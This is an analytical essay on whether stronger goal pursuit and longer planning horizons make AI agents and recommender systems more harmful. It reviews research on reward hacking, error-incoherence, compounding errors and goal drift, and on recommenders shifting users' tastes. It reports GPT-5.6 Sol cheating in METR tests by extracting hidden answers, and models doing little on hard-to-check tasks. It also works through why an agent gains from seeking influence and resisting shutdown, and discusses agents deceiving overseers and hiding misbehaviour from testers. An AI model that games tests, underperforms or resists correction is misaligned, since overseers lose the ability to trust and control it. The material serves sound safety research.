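Stronger pursuit is most likely to do harm when the measured objective differs from what people want, for instance because it omits something they value. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known example from a boat-racing game. Players try to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. Software that learned to maximise points found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but the software scored about 20% more on average than human players.

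The boat was highly successful at scoring points. An observer using MacDermott's method would predict its movements well by assuming that its goal was to score points, but not by assuming that its goal was to finish the race. This kind of reward hacking is therefore a failure only from the designers' point of view.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable systems exploit flawed rewards more. They built four simulated settings, including road traffic and a pandemic, and varied the model's size, its training time, the precision of its actions and the noise in its observations. More capable versions often earned a higher measured reward but a lower true reward. In a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, a capable controller kept cars from joining the motorway so that those already on it could drive fast.

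In some of Pan and colleagues' experiments, the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a certain level. A designer who had tested only weaker versions would have had little warning. But the experiments varied the systems' capability, so they leave open whether goal-directedness adds harm of its own.

### Why METR couldn't measure GPT-5.6 Sol

Reward hacking now interferes with the tests researchers use to track progress. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed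 information about the secret tests.

| How METR treated runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, because it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR judged from other test scores and the general trend that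 the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

METR believes that its prompts and the wording of its tasks can affect how often models cheat. The cheating harmed nobody directly, but the same behaviour would matter more in ordinary use, where a company that accepts software because it passes the tests may get a program that does nothing except pass them.

Models may fail in the opposite way, by trying too little, when no automatic test exists. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that seek the appearance of success, and that seem to "barely try at all" on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. This is one researcher's impression rather than a measurement, and the post suggests that the two behaviors have partly separate causes. If the impression is right, a single score for a model's goal-directedness would be misleading, because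 the same model pursues a target more strongly when success can be checked.

### Failures that serve no goal

The concern about reward hacking assumes that a failing system still pursues a goal consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned this assumption. He called the narrow pursuit of a wrong goal "supercoherence" and argued that intelligent beings are often incoherent. Humans, for example, undermine their own plans and change their objectives over time.

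Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned the idea into a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, and it runs from 0 to 1.

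Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that answers 14 every time has a squared error of 16, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has a squared error of 16, but its average answer is correct, so all the error is variance and its error-incoherence is 1. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of this split that works with probabilities.

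Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although they were about as accurate. Differences between questions therefore can't explain the result, but a model may also reason for longer because it is already confused.

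The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

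The researchers predict from these results that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but it can't correct an irreversible action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

### Objections to the "hot mess"

The most detailed criticism is *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, by RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong. He objects that error-incoherence is a ratio and doesn't show how large or dangerous the errors are. A superhuman system that almost never failed would count as highly incoherent if its few errors were random, while a broken model that gave the same answer to everything would count as coherent. He also thinks the results on size tend to show larger models being less incoherent. For Gemma 3, another family of open models, incoherence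 fell with size on four of five groups of questions.

Sohl-Dickstein, who also co-wrote the 2026 paper, apologised for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post but defended the paper. He claims only that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent. He also thinks random errors would be much safer than biased ones, because a model's unwanted goals would then differ between copies and over time. Another reply, apparently from a co-author, conceded that "coherence" was a confusing word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

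RobertM also objects that the paper assumes systems will not deliberately deceive their developers. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such a system would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true under the paper's definition of bias, but in the experiments a deceptive system would have shown bias only if it had acted on its plans while answering test questions, which it would have good reason to avoid.

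Other critics focus on what the measurements can support. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that even if the paper's definitions are sound, its experiments don't settle its conclusion. According to *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, "incoherence" covers at least three kinds of failure, each with its own cause and remedy. The debate has weakened the paper's forecast about advanced AI more than its finding about longer reasoning.

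### What each view predicts

| | Steady pursuit of a wrong target | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the task | The same kind of wrong result | Different results, some of them right |
| How failure looks to the user | Often like success | Often like a breakdown |
| Effect of many copies | Errors add up in one direction | Errors partly cancel in the total |
| Likely remedy | Correct the objective | Compare several attempts, or make actions reversible |

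Whether errors favour one side matters most for systemic harm. Suppose a system sets 10,000 bills and gets each one wrong by $10. If every error favours the company, customers lose $100,000 in total. If each error is equally likely to go either way, customers' net gain or loss is typically about $1,000. Those who were overcharged still lose, because they don't receive what others saved. A random action that shuts down a hospital's computers can also do as much damage as a planned one.

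The two views conflict less than their predictions suggest, because their evidence comes from different conditions. Hägele and colleagues believe that the objectives in their tasks had no meaningful flaws. They worry that when an objective is flawed, bias would come to dominate as models improve, since better models would get closer to the flawed target. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, exploited flaws in METR's tasks. Stronger pursuit would therefore make failures worse mainly when the target is wrong, while a model with a good target may need to pursue it more strongly.

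An experiment could test this by giving the same agents tasks of different lengths, with and without a deliberate loophole in the scoring. Researchers would run each task many times and record both the score and how well the agent achieved what the user wanted. If the agents were pursuing the score, it would stay high across runs while the real result suffered, and this gap would widen with stronger models. If they were incoherent, both measures would vary more between runs as the tasks got longer. The researchers could then move the loophole, similar to Kenton's test, and see whether the agents changed their behavior to exploit it.

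Researchers would need to choose carefully what to compare between runs. If an agent cheats in ten different ways, its behavior looks incoherent when they compare its code, even though its scores look consistent.

Such experiments may also become harder to interpret. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems grow more capable, because behaving well may also help a system pursue the wrong goal.

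## What does planning over longer periods add to the harm?

An agent that works for a month can do damage that it would not do in a minute. It has more chances to make a mistake, and its later steps may build on the earlier ones. It also has time to prepare, so an agent that plans well may find it worthwhile to first gain money, access or influence to use later. Chan and colleagues' definition of long-term planning covers both accumulated errors and plans to gain influence, although the errors result from unreliability and the plans work only if the agent is competent.

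### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single error ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes correctly in 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of its attempts. At 99.9% per step, it finishes correctly in 90%. A user who watched one step would hardly notice the difference between these agents. The first agent's chance of success falls to half after 69 steps, and the second's after 693.

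*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) separated this problem from planning by giving language models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. The models still failed as the tasks got longer, and their accuracy on each step also fell. If an agent's reliability dropped from 99% to 98% halfway through the 100 steps, its chance of success would be 22% instead of 37%. Accuracy fell partly because the models made more mistakes when the text they were working from contained their earlier ones. Larger models also had this weakness, but reasoning before each answer reduced it. *LEAD* (2026) also attributes many failures on long puzzles to errors in carrying out simple steps, and concludes that models need to break such tasks into parts.

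An agent is more reliable if it can correct its own mistakes. One that makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects nine in ten of its errors is as reliable as one that makes an error on 0.1% of steps and corrects none.

A failed task often leaves only unfinished work, but it does lasting damage when a step takes effect immediately and nobody can undo it. For example, an agent might delete old customer records before it has finished copying them. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a mistake, a run of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one.

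### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success is then

0.5^(*t*/*T*)

where *t* is the human working time and *T* is the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that manages a day's work half the time will manage two days' work a quarter of the time. The agent's 80% horizon should be 0.322 times its 50% horizon.

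Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview doesn't fit this prediction well. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, it should have an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours, but METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The 16 hours is only METR's lower bound, and a higher value would widen the gap, though METR considers its measurements unreliable in that range. Earlier models showed a similar gap. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant rate predicts about three times.

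In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had added a second number, *k*, to the formula:

0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*)

The failure rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for humans was about 0.37. The table applies both versions to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

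| Human time for the task | Success at a constant rate (*k* = 1) | Success at a falling rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes | 99% | 95% |
| 3.1 hours | 87% | 77% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 20% |

METR's estimate that Mythos completes 3.1-hour tasks 80% of the time falls between the two columns. A failure rate that falls as a task goes on improves the odds on very long tasks but worsens them on short tasks that must almost never fail. Ord warns that the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time is very uncertain, because Hamilton's curve and METR's own give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 but fit the data about equally well.

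The failure rate may also appear to fall because easy and hard tasks are averaged together, even if the rate is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 99% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. It will complete 74.5% of one-hour tasks and 45% of ten-hour tasks. If it had a 74.5% chance of getting through each hour of every task, it would complete only 5% of ten-hour tasks. Failures therefore seem to become rarer later in a task, because nearly all the long tasks that the agent completes are easy ones.

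Tasks that take people similar amounts of time can differ in how hard they are for an AI system. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third and never solved another third. Success also varies with the type of work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

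Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the kind of curve METR fits cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. He proposes using repeated runs instead. If the risk per hour is constant, two runs of a one-hour task expose an agent to as much risk as one run of a two-hour task. An agent that succeeds in both short runs more often than in the long one must therefore face a higher risk later in the task. Zhao's estimates pointed to such a rise for five leading models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

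This test assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour, and METR's data can't confirm that. The apparent rise could also mean that human time is just a loose measure of difficulty. Experiments that vary the length of otherwise similar tasks test this more directly. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 such runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant chance of failure per step fitted the results best. In the rest, strong models remained almost perfect up to a critical length and then declined sharply, so a user who had tried only shorter tasks would have had no warning.

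A constant failure rate is therefore a reasonable first guess, but a poor basis for deciding how long to let an agent run unsupervised. If differences between tasks explain most failures, a few trial runs of the same task would reveal much of the risk. If the failure rate rises during a task, the agent needs to be checked more closely towards the end, or restarted.

### Drifting away from the goal

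An agent can also carry out each step correctly but gradually stop pursuing the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* over more than 100,000 tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. They exposed agents to competing goals, or had them first pursue a different goal as a means to the assigned one, and compared the agents' behavior with a neutral baseline.

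All the agents drifted more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and the researchers put pressure on them to change course. This was partly because the agents became more likely to repeat patterns as the text grew longer. For example, an agent told to raise money for a charity might keep fundraising after it was time to spend the money, just because its record consisted of fundraising.

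This kind of drift can make a temporary goal permanent in practice, even without a hidden plan. An agent could therefore keep accumulating money or access without ever having calculated that this would be useful.

Models can also break down over long runs. In *Vending-Bench*, a test by Backlund and Petersson (2025), models manage a simulated vending machine. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) notes that even capable models could fail catastrophically over runs of more than 20 million tokens. This is consistent with Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors become less coherent as models take more actions.

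### Why influence can be worth waiting for

Now suppose that an agent makes no errors and can choose between two plans. It can earn 1 in every period, or it can earn nothing in the first period while it gains influence, and then earn 2 in every period after that. As in reinforcement learning, each period's reward counts for *γ* times as much as the one before. If both plans continue forever, their values are

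1 / (1 − *γ*) for earning at once, and 2*γ* / (1 − *γ*) for gaining influence first.

| Discount factor *γ* | Earn 1 in every period | Earn 0, then 2 in every period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 |

Gaining influence first is the better strategy whenever *γ* is above 0.5. This holds even if the agent doesn't value influence for its own sake and its designers never mention it. The same reasoning applies to other instrumental goals, such as information, computer access and remaining switched on. It would also apply to a recommender that changes what its users like so that they stay engaged later.

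A higher *γ* also makes a longer preparation worthwhile. With *γ* at 0.9, the agent could give up income for as many as six periods and still gain overall, compared with 68 periods at 0.99. Someone who watched only the early periods would see an agent that earned nothing and did no obvious harm.

The advantage of gaining influence first disappears if the run is short enough. With *γ* at 0.9, earning at once yields 1.9 over two periods, while gaining influence first yields 1.8. Over three periods, the values are 2.7 and 3.4. A firm deadline can therefore remove the incentive to gain influence first, provided the agent can't extend the deadline or carry its gains into another run.

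Instrumental goals are often harmless. A shop assistant who spends the first day learning the stock is also giving up sales for a later benefit. Instrumental goals do harm when the agent takes resources from people, or when it gains by preventing them from correcting it. With *γ* at 0.9, an agent that earns 1 per period and expects its operator to switch it off after the first period would lose 9 of its 10 units of value. If nothing in its objective counts against resisting the shutdown, it has a reason to resist.

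### Do language-model agents behave this way?

The calculation describes an ideal planner with a fixed objective. Developers may use a discount factor in training, but a finished language model doesn't necessarily weigh distant rewards by that number, so its behavior has to be tested.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests is a small example, because the model used an early submission to get information that would help with a later one. But that information was for a single task, so the example is weak evidence about whether a model would seek lasting influence over people.

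The drift experiments offer weaker evidence because Arike and colleagues assigned the intermediate goal themselves. They show that an agent may fail to drop such a goal, but not that it would choose one. Vending-Bench comes closer to the calculation, since a business can profit by investing early, but its best-known failures are breakdowns.

Any test of influence-seeking also has to give the agent an opportunity to seek influence, and researchers often create one by inventing a workplace where the agent's goal conflicts with its operators' plans. If the scenario leaves few other ways to reach the goal, the agent's choice shows what it can do under pressure but not how often it would do this in ordinary work. If the instructions conflict, apparent resistance may be an attempt to follow one of them. The agent may also treat the scenario as fiction or realise that it is a test. *Inherited Goal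 Drift* cites a 2025 paper titled *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*.

Recognising a test can bias the result in either direction. A model might behave badly because the story seems to need a villain, or behave well because it expects to be watched. Researchers could test whether an agent is seeking influence for later use or only acting out a story by keeping the opportunity the same and varying how long the agent expects to operate. If it is seeking influence for later use, it should do so more often when it has more time left to use it, whereas acting out a story gives it no such reason to change.

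### The case for banning capable long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that regulators can't wait for such experiments. They say that agents trained by reinforcement learning, and long-term planning agents in general, have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that a capable enough agent might succeed. Because testing is unlikely to uncover the danger in advance, they conclude that nobody should be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They also want mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents.

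The point about testing matters most because developers of other dangerous products can usually test them and fix what they find. A capable planner may behave well during a test because good behavior gets it released. It is also hard to test whether the planner would escape control, since giving it a real opportunity is dangerous and it may notice a fake one.

This reasoning would stop developers from building the system at all, which goes much further than Chan and colleagues' proposal to keep highly agentic systems out of certain sectors. But an agent may not act on an incentive, and the two-plan example shows that the incentive depends on the agent's objective, how long it expects to operate and whether it can keep what it gains. Developers might be able to change these conditions without giving up long tasks altogether. Cohen and colleagues could answer that developers who can't test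 for the dangerous tendency also can't confirm that the change has worked.

A regulator would also have to decide which systems count. METR's time horizon would be a poor criterion, because it measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent completes, and an agent might complete a long task by handling one problem after another without looking far ahead. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes regulating agents by how far they can act on their own, and rejects computing power as a measure of risk.

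Counting unsupervised actions would be easier than measuring foresight, and it would cover agents that do damage through accumulated errors. But it could miss a planner that needs only a few actions, such as one that drafts a company's ten-year strategy for managers who follow it without question. Cohen and colleagues' proposal would miss an unreliable agent that ruins a database without planning ahead.

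### What changes as agents become more reliable

Accumulated errors should become less of a problem for tasks of a given length. The best 80% horizon on METR's chart, meaning the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, rose from 1.5 to 3.1 hours when METR added Mythos in May 2026, according to Forecasting Research. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, though its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate.

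If people respond to lower error rates by giving agents longer tasks, the total damage could stay the same or grow. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step but takes ten times as many steps will make the same number of errors per run.

Greater reliability makes an agent more dependable over many steps, but it also makes seeking influence more worthwhile. Suppose that gaining influence takes 100 correct steps, all within the first period, and that an agent that fails earns nothing afterwards. With *γ* at 0.9, success is worth 18. At 99% reliability per step, the attempt succeeds 37% of the time and is worth 6.6 on average, so the agent does better by earning at once, which is worth 10. At 99.9%, the attempt is worth about 16, so the agent does better by seeking influence.

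The incentive should therefore grow as agents improve, unless developers change what the agents pursue, how long they run or what they can keep. If an agent is too unreliable to carry out such a plan, its behavior is little evidence of what it would do if it were more capable.

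## What do recommender systems show?

A recommender system only chooses what appears on a screen, but it chooses for enormous numbers of people without anyone approving each choice. Some companies have also trained their recommenders to plan ahead, so these systems could show whether planning further ahead causes harm in ordinary use.

### From the next click to the next month

The simplest recommender predicts how a user will react to each item, for example whether she will click on it or how long she will watch. It then ranks the items by a score that combines these predictions but does not include anything she does on later days.

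A recommender trained by reinforcement learning also counts later reactions. Suppose people who see video A watch it for 5 minutes and then watch 20 more minutes of other videos over the next two weeks. For video B, the figures are 4 minutes and 30 minutes. A system that maximises immediate watch time will choose A, while one that gives later viewing nearly full weight will choose B. Video B could be the first lesson of a guitar course or the first episode of a conspiracy series, and watch time doesn't distinguish between them.

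Reinforcement learning can optimise over a user's session rather than over weeks, as the method in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) does. Many systems optimise over an even shorter period. According to *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023), most work on industrial recommenders still optimised each recommendation separately.

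### Which platforms have said they plan ahead

YouTube has published the most about its recommender systems. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a production system that picked candidate recommendations from millions of videos. Its stated aim was each user's long-term satisfaction, measured by signals such as clicks and watch time. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) describes another deployed YouTube system, which turns short-term predictions into a list of recommendations optimised for long-term satisfaction.

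The evidence for other companies is less detailed. For Meta, Chan and colleagues cite a description of Horizon, a general toolkit for reinforcement learning that Facebook released in 2018, but this doesn't show how the main feed ranks posts. For Spotify, they cite an engineering article from 2021. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) describes a system at the Chinese company Kuaishou that learns from whether users come back. These are the dates when the companies disclosed such systems, and the companies may have started using them earlier or stopped since.

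YouTube researcher Minmin Chen said in 2019 that the new algorithm could "lead the users towards a different state", according to the New Statesman. The magazine found this sinister, and described the aim as broadening people's tastes so that they spend more time on the site. "State" is also the standard term in reinforcement learning for the situation a system faces, so the remark is weak evidence of intent to manipulate people. But it does show that the designers expected recommendations to change users.

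YouTube's 2018 system also planned less thoroughly than an ideal learner would. It learned from records of what earlier recommenders had shown people. For each video, it counted the viewing that followed, but it did not correct for how its own later recommendations would have differed from the old ones. Chen and colleagues left this out because a full correction makes the estimates very noisy. The system could learn that people who saw a certain video went on to watch more, but it could not easily learn a sequence in which one recommendation prepares a user for the next. Retraining on new records may partly make up for this. The 2026 method corrects for several steps at once, which should make such sequences easier to learn.

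### Why a longer horizon could change users

Some tastes are easier for a recommender to satisfy than others. It may have more videos about one subject, or people with strong opinions may be easier to predict. Moving a user towards such a taste brings no immediate reward, so a system can benefit from it only if its reward includes later clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested a recommender system on simulated readers of political news. The system made 30 recommendations to each reader, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earned one point per click and gave later clicks almost as much weight as immediate ones (*γ* = 0.999). The "strong left" reader began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. The other four types of reader ranged from moderate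 left to strong right.

The simulation assumed that articles from the opposing side make partisan readers more partisan. Each right-wing article shown to a left-wing reader multiplied her chance of clicking on left-wing articles, which was capped at 75%, by a random factor that averaged more than 1. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption on research that found such an effect on social media, but they greatly simplified the effect.

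The best sequence of articles depends on the horizon. Suppose the factor is always 1.1 and the reader is already known to be the strong left one. Showing her a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks, because she is less likely to click on it. But it also raises her chance of clicking on each later left-wing article from 40% to 44%, so eight of those articles make up for the loss. With 30 recommendations, the best plan is to show seven right-wing articles and then 23 left-wing ones, which gets about 18 clicks, compared with 12 for showing only left-wing articles. With eight recommendations, showing only left-wing articles would be best.

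The software in the simulation learned a plan of this kind. With left-wing readers, it first tested what they liked, then showed them mostly right-wing articles, and finally returned to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It couldn't change centrists' tastes, so it recommended what they already liked. It also used the same strategy on types of reader that were not in its training.

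However, manipulation brought few extra clicks. A crude alternative got about as many by choosing sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then keeping to whichever had done best. It also polarised some readers by accident. A company might therefore lose little engagement by avoiding deliberate polarisation, but the software repeatedly learned that strategy when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

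The simulated readers couldn't get annoyed and leave, and nothing outside the feed changed their views. If unwelcome articles drove real users away, software optimizing over the same long horizon could learn to avoid the strategy. The simulation shows that software can discover manipulation when manipulation helps it meet its objective, but not how often that would be the case on a real platform.

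### Comparing horizons in simulation

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared short-sighted and long-horizon recommenders on the same simulated users. The users gradually adopted tastes that suited what they expected to see. Their choices were more predictable when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting them toward those tastes.

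Whether a change in a user's tastes is a problem can't be judged from engagement alone, because she may enjoy what she now sees. Carroll and colleagues therefore also scored the items she chose by her original tastes and by the tastes she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They trained a second version of each recommender to do well on engagement and both of these scores.

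| Measure | Short-sighted, engagement only | Long-horizon, engagement only | Short-sighted, all three measures | Long-horizon, all three measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement by current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value by original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value by tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

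When engagement was the only objective, the longer horizon raised engagement by 31% but lowered the total by 35%. Users got almost nothing from what they chose, by the standards of their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less.

When the objective included all three measures, the longer planning horizon gave the better total. As with reward hacking, planning therefore did damage only when the objective was flawed. Here, the flawed objective ignored changes in taste.

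Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting where manipulation would be rewarded, and they warn that not every real setting does this. Random recommendations are also a rough stand-in for natural development, since nobody's tastes develop through random exposure. A large change in tastes isn't necessarily bad, either. Someone who discovers classical music through a recommender may be glad that her tastes changed.

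### A short-sighted system can still learn to change users

The incentive can remain even when *γ* is set to zero and only the next reward counts, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They trained 20 simulated news recommenders in parallel to predict clicks. At regular intervals, the training procedure replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.

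No individual recommender learned from later clicks, but one that happened to make its users more predictable would score better at the next comparison, and the procedure would copy it. Users' interests changed faster and further than without this selection, and the mix of users who stayed on the service also changed faster. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, so tests of less accurate ones would not have revealed it.

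The simulation assumed that seeing an article increases interest in similar ones, so users' interests would have changed somewhat even without selection, but selection made the change larger. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the recommenders between separate groups of users so that no recommender would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in two simpler tests but not in the news simulation.

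Companies can create the same kind of selection by hand. If a platform tries two short-sighted recommenders for a month and keeps the one that brings more people back, it may choose the one that changed its users more. The company is then selecting for effects over a longer period than either recommender optimizes for, which an inspector who looked only at the value of *γ* would miss.

### What the feed experiments varied

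The best-known field experiments compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to study about 23,000 consenting Facebook users and 21,000 consenting Instagram users around the 2020 US election. They randomly gave some of these users chronological feeds for three months.

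People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw roughly half as much uncivil content, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. The chronological feeds had no significant effect on political polarisation or knowledge. Meta made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, so the results might have differed under its normal algorithm.

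A chronological feed follows a fixed rule and pursues no measurable target, so it has less goal-directedness and underspecification than a ranked feed. The experiment varied agency in that sense. Its results don't support a simple link between agency and harm, because the less agentic feed showed users less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources. The experiment also changed the whole ranking system at once, so it can't isolate the effect of planning.

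In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter by comparing posts from the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 users in early 2023. Among political posts, 62% in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose. The ranking relied on predicted reactions to each post, so a system can promote hostile content without planning how to change anyone.

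Two experiments on X (formerly Twitter) measured effects on users' opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from chronological to ranked became more conservative on several issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed users' party identification or their hostility towards the other party.

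The difference probably arose because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after turning the ranking off. This lasting influence, if it is a harm at all, could be a delayed harm in Chan and colleagues' sense. The algorithm doesn't have to plan for the influence to last, because a click on "follow" is enough.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run on X without the platform's help. For ten days during the 2024 election campaign, a browser extension moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. Seeing fewer of these posts made people's feelings towards the other party about two points warmer on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. This is good evidence that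 ranking can affect attitudes, but the experiment varied the content of the feed rather than the agency of the system behind it.

Audits of YouTube are more relevant because YouTube says it has used long-horizon methods. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* found that the algorithm did not lead the vast majority of users to extremist content, but did narrow the range of views they saw. *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions* (2025) compared recommendations for automated accounts with assigned emotional preferences to those for control accounts. It notes that people seek out harmful material even without a recommender, and that systems that learn from their behaviour will reproduce that pattern. Neither audit could compare YouTube with a version that doesn't plan ahead, so they can't show whether planning made the results better or worse.

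### How to isolate the planning horizon

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a live experiment that YouTube ran, in which a recommender optimized for later as well as immediate engagement produced significantly more engagement than the existing short-sighted one. This tests the effect of the planning horizon much more directly than a comparison with a chronological feed does. But the experiment measured engagement, which would rise whether users found better videos or developed tastes that were easier to satisfy.

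The live tests of the 2018 system can't provide the missing evidence. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they compared each version of the statistical correction with the one before it.

Old data can't settle the question either, because ratings already on file can't reflect how a new recommender might change the reviewers' tastes. *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems* (2023) tested models based on reinforcement learning on collections of reviews, varying *γ*, the weight given to future rewards, from 0 to 0.99. The models received less reward as *γ* rose. The researchers suspect that these collections contain hardly any long-term effects.

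A proper experiment would randomly assign users to two recommenders with the same data, model and measure of engagement, but different values of *γ*. It would run for months, and nobody would replace or retune either system according to how its users behaved, because doing so would reintroduce the selection that Krueger and colleagues found. A third group with random or chronological recommendations would show how tastes change without either system.

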